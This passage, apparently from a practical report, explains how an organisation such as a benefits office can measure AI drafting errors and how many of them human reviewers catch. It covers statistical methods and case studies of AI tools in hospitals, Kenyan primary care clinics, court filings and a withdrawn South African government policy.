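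Reviewers can also learn to recognise the test. *Aviation Security*, a 2016 report by the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), describes covert tests in which people tried to carry prohibited items past airport screeners. When an outside contractor repeated the tests at 40 airports, screeners did worse than in the tests run by local staff. Officials suspected that the local tests had not stayed secret, and staff at seven of the ten airports GAO contacted had trouble finding testers the screeners wouldn't know. In the benefits office, someone outside the review team should choose the seeded errors and vary their type and timing. Otherwise caseworkers may learn to spot the seeded drafts and read the rest less carefully.

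### Estimating missed errors from overlap

The overlap calculation that estimated how many errors both checkers had missed can also test the caseworkers. If two of them check the same drafts independently, the first finds n₁ faulty drafts, the second finds n₂, and m of these are the same, the estimated total is

n₁ × n₂ / m

Suppose two caseworkers each check the same 300 drafts. The first finds 10 faulty drafts, the second finds 9, and 6 of these were found by both. The estimated total number of faulty drafts is 10 × 9 / 6 = 15. Together they found 13, so about two remain undetected. The first caseworker found 6 of the second's 9, a catch rate of about 67%, and the second found 6 of the first's 10, or 60%. The office needs to know which drafts each person marked, so both should save their findings before they discuss them.

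For small counts, statisticians often use Chapman's version, (n₁ + 1)(n₂ + 1) / (m + 1) − 1, which gives 14.7 here and still works if the two lists share no items.

False alarms make the estimate too high. If the first caseworker also marked two sound drafts, the simple formula would give 12 × 9 / 6 = 18. Ecologists have the same problem when they identify animals from DNA, as *"Not Used Elsewhere" Is Not "Unused" in a Lean Formalization* (2026) explains. A misread sample creates a "ghost" animal that nobody catches again, which inflates the estimated population. The office should confirm each error before counting it.

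Errors that are hard for everyone to see make a capture-recapture estimate too low. Briand and colleagues tested such estimates on software requirements documents with known defects. With fewer than four inspectors, no method was accurate enough, and most estimates were too low. El Emam and Laitenberger (2001), in *Evaluating capture-recapture models with two inspectors*, got better results in a simulation, but the method they recommend works well only when its assumptions hold. An office with two reviewers should treat the estimate as a minimum.

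### When to measure again

A new model version, prompt or type of case can make errors easier or harder to see, so the office should measure the catch rate again as well as the error rate. It should also measure the catch rate again after a change of review team or a large change in the team's caseload.

Unannounced model updates make it harder to compare results over time. *Beyond accuracy* (2026), a study of AI in public services, repeated some runs about five months later using a model name that didn't fix the version, so it couldn't separate the effects of different settings from changes over time. An office that uses such a name should ask the supplier for a fixed version or measure again at regular intervals.

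### Control charts and sequential tests

A control chart helps distinguish a real change from chance. The office plots a number every month and draws limits around its usual value, typically three standard deviations either way. If the usual value is 34 corrections in 1,000 drafts, the standard deviation is about 5.8, so the limits are about 17 and 52. The office wouldn't need to explain a month with 28 corrections, but it should run an audit if there were only 10.

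The chart of corrections requires no extra checking, but it can miss two changes that cancel out. If the error rate doubles and the catch rate halves, caseworkers still correct about 34 drafts. The office could also chart the number of faulty drafts in a monthly sample of 200 taken before review. It would normally find about 10, and 19 or more would signal a rise in the error rate. If the error rate doubled, the chart would have about a 59% chance of showing it each month. If the rate rose only to 7%, the chance would be about 11%.

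A sequential test stops as soon as the evidence is strong enough, instead of waiting for a fixed sample. Suppose the office has a better model with an error rate of 1%, and wants to know after an update whether the rate is still 1% or has risen to 5%. It checks random drafts one at a time, adding 1 point for each sound draft and subtracting 39 for each faulty one. A faulty draft changes the score more because it is five times as likely at 5% as at 1%, while a sound draft is only slightly more likely at 1% than at 5%. The office concludes that the rate is still 1% if the score reaches +72, and that it has risen to 5% if the score falls to −72 or below. Whichever of the two rates is true, the test has at most about a 5% chance of reaching the wrong conclusion. It takes about 110 drafts on average if the rate is 1% and about 80 if it is 5%, compared with about 180 for a fixed sample of similar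 reliability.

### Stopping full review

At an error rate of 4.9%, the benefits office should keep its full review. If it gets a better model, it could stop the full review once it has good evidence that the error rate is below the break-even rate of 3%. About 100 audited drafts without a fault would give 95% confidence by the rule of three (99 by the exact formula).

Rechecking 40 verdicts is not enough to show that errors are rare. *We Fixed the Scorer First* (2026), a study of AI code review, describes a second check of 40 verdicts that found no disagreement, but the true disagreement rate could still be as high as about 7%. A model did the second check, so it might also have made the same errors as the first.

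A good model can easily fail a test that allows no faults. The office can allow one or two if it checks more drafts.

| Drafts audited | Faulty drafts allowed | Chance of passing at a true rate of 0.5% | At 1% | At 4.9% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99 | 0 | 61% | 37% | 0.7% |
| 157 | 1 | 81% | 53% | 0.3% |
| 208 | 2 | 91% | 65% | 0.2% |

The office has to choose a row before it starts. If it starts over after every failure, it will eventually pass by luck. With a true rate of exactly 3%, its chance of passing the first test is about 5% in one attempt, but about 40% over ten.

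If auditors find only 80% of faulty drafts, the office needs about 124 clean drafts instead of 99. If they find every faulty draft but the office values the harm to a claimant at 600 minutes, as in the earlier example, the break-even rate falls to just under 1% and the office needs about 310.

An average below 3% can hide a group with a much higher rate. A random sample of 100 drafts would include only about ten for self-employed claimants. Even if 10% of that group's drafts were faulty, there would be about a one-in-three chance that none of those ten were. The office should therefore test the group's drafts separately and keep reviewing them until they pass. In a checklist on human intervention, the European Union's data protection supervisor accepts lighter oversight for lower-risk uses but expects organisations to define and document that oversight in every case (EDPS, 2026).

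### Keeping an audit, and the ability to return

Once the office stops full review, it no longer has corrections to count and could miss a rise in the error rate. It should keep auditing a random sample. If it audits 50 drafts a month, it might start a larger test whenever two or more are faulty. This would happen in about 9% of months at an error rate of 1%, and in 72% at 5%.

The office should resume full review more readily than it stops it. Unnecessary review at an error rate of 1% wastes about four minutes of staff time per draft. Skipping necessary review at 4.9% wastes about the same amount of time and also sends about 34 more wrong decisions to claimants each month. If an audit produces a signal, the office can review every draft while the larger test is under way.

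This plan works only if caseworkers can still find errors. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* cites a study of colonoscopies. After clinics introduced AI assistance, doctors working without it found a type of precancerous bowel growth in 22.4% of examinations, down from 28.4% before. The study was observational, so a different mix of patients may explain part of the fall.

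If the benefits office went without full review for so long that caseworkers caught only 35% of errors, resuming the six-minute review at an error rate of 4.9% would take more staff time than it saved until they regained their skills.

Retraining takes time too. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* gives an example in which staff lose 10% of their skill each period and new training first helps in the fourth period after a problem begins. To stay above the required skill level until then, staff have to start about 37% above it. Until the training helps, reviewers can partly compensate by querying more drafts. In the paper's model, raising the false alarm rate from 5% to 20% increases the share of errors that unpractised staff catch from 21.5% to 50.6%.

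Some industries set minimum amounts of practice. American reactor operators must work at least seven eight-hour or five twelve-hour shifts per quarter, or complete 40 hours under supervision before they resume. Airport screeners in the United States need retraining after 15 days away from screening. The benefits office could rotate the monthly audit among its caseworkers, but at an error rate of 1%, an audit of 50 drafts would include a faulty one only about every second month. Seeded errors would give caseworkers more to find and show the office whether they could still find them.

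## Error rates and review in deployed tools: medicine, law and public administration

The benefits office example uses invented figures for the error rate, the catch rate and the cost of a mistake. Real deployments usually provide only some of these figures. Medicine provides the most, because researchers there often compare a tool's drafts with the patient's record.

### Summaries of hospital records

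IP Insights is a tool in Epic's hospital records software that summarises a patient's notes for ward doctors and nurses. In an August 2026 preprint, Bodanki, Capone and colleagues evaluated 706 of its summaries from a group of seven hospitals. They built a detector that splits a summary into separate pieces of information and marks those it classifies as hallucinated. They developed it on 30 summaries, tested it on five and applied it to the other 671, where it marked 11.79% of 40,452 pieces. Yesil Science's *Hospital AI Tool Hallucinates Twelve Percent of Time* (2026) gives this main result in its title, but the twelve percent is a share of pieces of information, not of summaries.

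At 12%, an average summary of 60 pieces contained about seven marked ones. Unless the errors were concentrated in a few summaries, most summaries contained at least one, so a doctor who took 12% to mean that seven out of eight summaries had no errors would be badly wrong.

The detector also makes mistakes. In the five test summaries, it disagreed with doctors on nine of 295 pieces (96.95% agreement). At a rate of 11.79%, it would mark about 35 pieces as errors in a sample of that size. If all nine disagreements were false alarms, the true rate would be closer to 9%, and if all nine were missed errors, it would be closer to 15%. Five summaries are also too few to show how the detector performs on other kinds of patient. The error rate also gives a wrong date the same weight as a wrong drug.

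The tool used an average of only 5.8% of the available notes. A fact that appears only in the unused notes can't reach the summary, though hospital notes repeat each other so much that this doesn't mean 94% of the useful information was missing. When the researchers compared 385 pairs of regenerated summaries, only 37.9% had the same meaning. A doctor's careful check of one version therefore doesn't cover the version a colleague may see later.

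The clinicians who use the summaries are the only reviewers. In a survey, 97.8% found the tool easy to use, but only 45.9% were comfortable relying on it with little verification. Checking a whole summary at ten seconds per piece of information would take ten minutes, enough time for a clinician to read a good part of the notes. Inova Health System introduced what appears to be the same tool to speed up the reading of records, according to AMIA's *From Flood to Focus* (2026), and a full check would use up much of the time saved. Bodanki and colleagues measured the tool's error rate but not how many of the errors clinicians noticed.

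### Drafts that doctors edit and sign

When a patient leaves hospital, a doctor writes a summary of the stay. Small, Austrian and colleagues (2025) tested AI drafts of these summaries at NYU Langone Health in New York, in *Evaluating Hospital Course Summarization by an Electronic Health Record-Based Large Language Model*. The pilot covered 100 admissions, according to *How NYU Langone is combating ‘automation bias’* in Becker's Hospital Review. Residents, who are doctors in specialist training, edited less of the AI summaries than of those written by physicians. But the senior doctors who reviewed the notes found more inaccuracies in the AI drafts.

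The residents made fewer edits to the AI drafts, possibly because the drafts read well, but the senior doctors' verdicts show that fewer edits did not mean fewer errors. If the hospital had counted only the residents' edits, it would have concluded that the AI drafts were better. The verdicts do not show what share of the errors the residents corrected.

Stanford Medicine ran a smaller pilot from August 2025 on a 24-bed hospital unit. Every morning, 11 doctors received an email with a draft summary for each of their patients, which they were free to ignore (Stanford University, 2026). epocrates reports that the most common problem was missing information (25%), followed by factual mistakes (20%) and invented content (2%). It doesn't specify whether these are percentages of drafts, so they can't be compared with the rate for IP Insights. Even so, a search for hallucinations alone would probably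 have missed most of the problems.

Some of the omitted events happened after the program had written the draft overnight, and some of the omitted laboratory results were stored outside the notes that the model read. To find these omissions, a reviewer would have had to know what had happened to the patient since or look in the other systems, because comparing the draft with the notes would not have revealed them. Five of seven doctors saved time, but the median saving was at most 2.9 minutes per summary and wasn't statistically significant, which leaves little time for a longer check. Average burnout scores fell from 1.75 to 1.20 on a scale from 0 to 4, however, so doctors may value such drafts even when they save almost no time.

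The most useful figures come from a trial in a children's emergency department, reported in *Doctors Miss AI Errors in Emergency Discharge Summaries* (Yesil, 2026). The researchers randomly assigned 153 children to discharge documents assembled by staff from templates or drafted by a language model on the hospital's own computers. The final analysis covered 117 children, 58 of them with AI drafts. A doctor reviewed every draft before signing it, and the researchers compared the drafts with the signed versions.

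| Type of error in the AI drafts | Errors | Corrected by doctors | Catch rate | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statement without support in the record | 22 | 18 | 82% | 60% to 95% |
| Abbreviation expanded wrongly | 22 | 6 | 27% | 11% to 50% |
| Both types | 44 | 24 | 55% | |

The intervals assume that the errors were independent, but even with so few errors, the gap between the two types is too large to plausibly be due to chance. It resembles the gap that Beck and colleagues found between misread values and broken counting rules. A doctor who has just examined the child can easily notice an unsupported statement. A wrongly expanded abbreviation is harder to notice because it appears where the doctor expects the correct expansion, and the doctor has to recall what the original abbreviation stood for.

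Doctors edited 48 of the 58 drafts (83%) but missed 20 of the 44 errors. A hospital that used the edit rate as a sign of careful review would not have known about the missed errors. The researchers rated no discrepancy in any of the 117 final medical records as seriously consequential, and families understood the AI-drafted documents about as well as the others. However, only 58 of the records were AI-drafted, so the rate of serious errors in such records could still be as high as 5%.

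### Notes from recorded consultations

Ambient scribes listen to a consultation and write the clinical note. In the outpatient trial described in *Performance, acceptability, and impact of ambient listening scribe technology*, 47% of the staff who answered a survey had seen hallucinations in the notes. These included drugs, allergies, blood pressure readings and smoking habits that nobody had discussed. Of all respondents, 9% said hallucinations were frequent.

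The 47% is the share of staff who had seen at least one hallucination, so it depends on how many notes each person has read. If everyone had read 50 notes and noticed every hallucination, hallucinations in 1.3% of notes would be enough to produce that figure. If everyone had read only five, the rate would have to be about 12%. The survey also misses hallucinations that nobody noticed, which matter most to reviewers.

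Such a survey can still help clinicians decide what to look for. A clinician could read the allergies and medicines in the note aloud before the patient leaves, since the patient can easily confirm them. Some faults were subtler. In the survey, 16% of respondents had seen bias in the notes, and one doctor complained that the tool emphasised "the more minor problems". A check for invented facts would not catch that kind of misplaced emphasis. Staff stressed that clinicians had to keep reviewing the notes before accepting them, although some considered the errors tolerable.

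### AI Consult in Kenya

Penda Health runs primary care clinics in and around Nairobi. Most of its patients see clinical officers, who have three years of training and a one-year internship. Since February 2024, Penda's records system has included AI Consult, which uses a general-purpose OpenAI model to comment on clinicians' notes. The model checks the clinician's work, but the clinician still has to decide whether each comment is right, so either can let errors through.

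In the first version, clinicians pressed a button to ask for advice. Penda's own quality team audited 100 random cases and found no harmful advice in the 99 it rated. For *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (2026), Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues later had a panel of doctors review 1,469 cases from July to September 2024. The panel found hallucinations in 3.4% of the responses and potentially harmful recommendations in 7.8%.

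Chance can't explain the difference between the two reviews. If 7.8% of responses were harmful, the probability of finding none in 99 would be about 0.03%. The reviewers probably applied different standards. The panel considered only 2.5% of the responses a major concern, and at that rate a sample of 99 would contain none about 8% of the time. The 2.5% figure is also uncertain, because one doctor contributed 10 of the 37 major cases and a later audit found that many of them were matters of judgement.

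The most common hallucinations with an identifiable cause were misread drug names and abbreviations. Doctors in the children's emergency department usually missed this type of error. In one case, a clinician used "FGC" for "fair general condition", and the model expanded it as "female genital circumcision". The model also applied a general rule where it didn't fit, flagging a blood oxygen level of 95% as abnormal when it is normal at Nairobi's altitude of about 1,800 metres.

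Agweyu and colleagues also found that clinicians adopted the harmful advice fully in 25 of the 115 cases and partly in 42, and did not act on it in the other 48, a catch rate of 42% (95% confidence interval 33% to 51%). Harmful advice appeared in the final notes of 4.6% of the cases reviewed. Follow-up found no patient who had suffered as a result.

Clinicians seemed much less receptive to good advice. By the researchers' calculation, they followed 22% of the beneficial recommendations and 58% of the harmful ones. A general reluctance to revise notes, rather than a preference for bad advice, could explain much of this gap, since clinicians made no changes in response to the model in 62% of all cases. In most of the major cases, the model had failed to object to something, such as a wrong treatment that the clinician had already entered. Clinicians who then changed nothing appeared to follow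 harmful advice, while those who changed nothing after good advice appeared to reject it. The 42% of harmful recommendations that clinicians did not follow would then partly measure how often they corrected their own mistakes without help.

Penda rebuilt the tool in January 2025. The new version runs automatically when a clinician finishes a section of the record and shows a green, yellow or red signal. A red signal opens a message that the clinician has to acknowledge. Penda had first considered running the tool when a patient left for the laboratory or pharmacy, but by then clinicians had usually explained the next steps and found it awkward to take them back. Penda also relaxed the rules for red alerts about incomplete medical histories, because frequent alerts led clinicians to ignore them.

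*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) compared nearly 40,000 visits to clinicians with and without an AI decision support tool. A panel of doctors who didn't know which clinicians had the tool rated a sample of 5,666 visits. Clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer errors in diagnosis and 13% fewer in treatment. OpenAI funded the study and took part in the analysis.

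These are relative reductions from high error rates. The published figures imply that the panel found treatment errors in about 57% of visits without the tool and 49% with it. The signals distinguished better visits from worse ones, but far from perfectly.

| Final signal for that part of the visit | Visits with a diagnosis error | Visits with a treatment error |
|---|---|---|
| Red | 46% | 68% |
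| Yellow | 35% | 54% |
| Green | 21% | 34% |

The treatment signal was green in many visits where the panel saw a treatment error. For the choice of tests, the signal did not help, because the error rate was about 30% whatever the colour. Some of these errors are open to dispute, since pairs of doctors who rated the same visit agreed only slightly more often than chance (κ between 0.22 and 0.29).

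Penda's managers tracked the share of visits that ended with a red signal still active. During the first weeks it was 35% to 40% in both groups, even though only one group could see the signals. Managers then made the tool faster, appointed respected colleagues to coach others, and told each clinician how their figure compared with everyone else's. The share fell to 20% among clinicians with the tool and stayed at 40% among the rest. The reduction in treatment errors was also larger after the coaching began (13%, compared with a statistically uncertain 4% before).

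The measure rewards clinicians for satisfying an alert even when the alert is wrong. In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, by Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, experts examined 1,000 red alerts from a later trial and judged 4.2% to be unsafe or inappropriate to some degree. A clinician who never left a red alert showing would have satisfied those too. By the end of Korom and colleagues' study, the tenth of clinicians with the lowest figures had reached zero on this measure. Penda could guard against clinicians following unsafe alerts by also tracking how often they reject them.

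For now, ignoring good alerts seems to be the bigger problem. In the trial, clinicians followed 19.5% of the red alerts fully, 57.3% partly and 23.2% not at all. The experts considered 716 of the 1,000 decisions unjustified, and in at least 634 of those they had rated the advice as safe and appropriate, or mostly so.

The trial randomly assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without AI Consult and followed their patients for 14 days. Treatment failed for 2.2% of patients in the group with the tool and 2.0% in the group without it. After adjustment for differences between clinics and clinicians, treatment failure was estimated to be less likely with the tool, but neither difference was statistically significant. Notes and treatment plans were better with the tool, and the median consultation took 11 minutes in both groups.

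In one study, doctors on the rating panel saw treatment errors in about half of all visits, but in the other, treatment failed for only about one patient in fifty. The studies covered different patients, but most of the errors the panel counted evidently do no harm that shows within two weeks. An office that uses the panel's error rate in the break-even formula should therefore not assign every error the cost of a failed treatment.

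### Invented citations in court filings

Lawyers have filed documents that cite cases which don't exist. Malinga (2026), in *‘Cognitive surrender’ fuels AI hallucinations*, reports a count by Willy Seyama, who is developing a product that checks AI-generated text. By July 2026, Seyama had found 59 prominent cases of AI hallucination worldwide, in all fields. Of the 29 from 2025, 14 were in law. The list is clearly a selection, since the solicitors' regulator for England and Wales alone received 42 reports of possible AI misuse in a year.

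Neither number is an error rate, because an invented citation becomes a known case only if a model produces it, the lawyer misses it, someone else notices it and the incident becomes public. The table shows three hypothetical situations that produce the same count, each with 100,000 filings that lawyers drafted with AI.

| Drafts with an invented citation | Share that lawyers catch | Faulty filings | Share that becomes public | Known cases |
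|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 (0.2%) | 0% | 200 | 25% | 50 |
| 1,000 (1%) | 90% | 100 | 50% | 50 |
| 10,000 (10%) | 99% | 100 | 50% | 50 |

The count therefore can't show whether the models are poor or the lawyers careless. A rising count could mean that lawyers check less, that more of them use AI, or that judges and opponents have started to look up every citation. Calculating an error rate would also require the number of AI-assisted filings, which is hard to establish because lawyers don't always disclose whether they used AI.

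Legal cases make up a large share of Seyama's list, probably in part because errors in lawsuits are more likely to be caught. The other side has a strong reason to look up each citation, and a legal database can quickly show that a case doesn't exist. An internal report may have no reader with a similar reason to check it for false statements.

Tests of legal models, such as Harvey LAB-AA, measure error rates only on set tasks. A law firm could measure fairly cheaply how often its own model makes citation errors and how often its reviewers catch them, by looking up every citation in a random sample of the model's drafts and in the filed versions of those drafts. A program can confirm that a case exists, but a lawyer still has to read it to see whether it supports the argument. Solicitors in England and Wales have to check every citation whatever the result, so the figures would help the firm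 find weak reviewers and weak tools.

### References in a government policy

South Africa withdrew its draft national policy on AI after readers found AI-generated references that nobody could verify. According to Malinga, Seyama also lists documents by large international consulting firms that contained invented information. So a lack of resources doesn't explain all such failures.

Errors reached publication in the South African case, but the case provides neither an error rate nor a catch rate. Calculating them would require the references in the original draft, including any false ones that officials removed before publication. Looking up a reference takes a few minutes, while a withdrawal makes the government lose its whole timetable and some of its credibility, so checking references is worthwhile even if very few are false.

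Seyama recommends several rounds of checking before publication and suggests asking the AI tool to review its own output. Such a review is a poor substitute for opening the source, since Claude missed most of the errors planted in its own texts in Song's experiments. A catalogue search is a quicker and more reliable way to check whether a publication exists.

Invented references are also unusually easy to detect, because anyone who reads a public document can look them up. A caseworker's summary of a benefit claim or an asylum interview is confidential. If it omits a sentence that supports the claim, only the caseworker and perhaps the applicant could notice, and the applicant may never see the summary. Public incidents therefore provide little evidence of the errors in individual decisions, and an authority can't conclude that its summaries are accurate just because it has had no scandal.

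The hospital studies are a better guide to what such an authority should measure, because case summaries, like summaries of hospital notes, condense a long file for someone who has to make a decision and has little time to read. The authority would need to count errors by summary as well as by fact, check what the tool had not read, and compare the drafts with the versions that caseworkers relied on. It shouldn't use the 11.79% figure as an estimate for its own tool, because that figure comes from one product, one kind of record and one detector.

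### What organisations measured and what they changed

The next table compares the cases. The error figures have different denominators, so they don't rank the tools.

| Case | Error figure | Catch rate |
|---|---|---|
| IP Insights summaries | 11.79% of pieces of information | No figure |
| NYU Langone hospital summaries | More inaccuracies than in physicians' drafts | No figure |
| Stanford hospital summaries | Missing information 25%, mistakes 20%, inventions 2% | No figure |
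| Children's emergency documents | 44 errors of two types in 58 drafts | 82% and 27% |
| Notes from recorded consultations | 47% of surveyed staff had seen hallucinations | No figure |
| AI Consult, first version | Harmful advice in 7.8% of responses | 42% |
| AI Consult, red alerts in the trial | 4.2% unsafe or inappropriate | No figure |
| Court filings and the South African policy | No figure | No figure |

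Only two of these cases include a catch rate, and in both, reviewers caught about half of the errors, well below the 70% that the benefits office assumes. With a catch rate of 50%, the office's break-even error rate would rise from about 3% to 4.1%. At an error rate of 4.9%, its six-minute review would still save staff time, but only just over one minute per draft.

Penda is the clearest example of an organisation that acted on its measurements. Its managers were confident enough to extend the tool after an audit of 100 cases, and they changed the alerts because of false alarms. But the audit found no harmful advice, while a larger review later found 7.8%, so the managers had relied on a figure that depended heavily on who was judging. The measure they used most, the share of visits that ended in red, showed whether clinicians accepted the tool's advice but not whether they recognised its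 mistakes.

In the hospital cases, existing routines seem to have determined the amount of review. Doctors sign discharge documents because they always have, and the signature is required however many errors the draft contains. In the children's emergency department trial, researchers compared 58 drafts with their signed versions and found that doctors were good at removing unsupported statements but poor at noticing wrong abbreviations. A hospital with that result could improve its check with little extra work. It could give the model a list of the department's own abbreviations, or have the software show the original abbreviation next to each expansion, rather than ask for more careful reading in general. It could then compare another batch of drafts to see whether the errors had gone.
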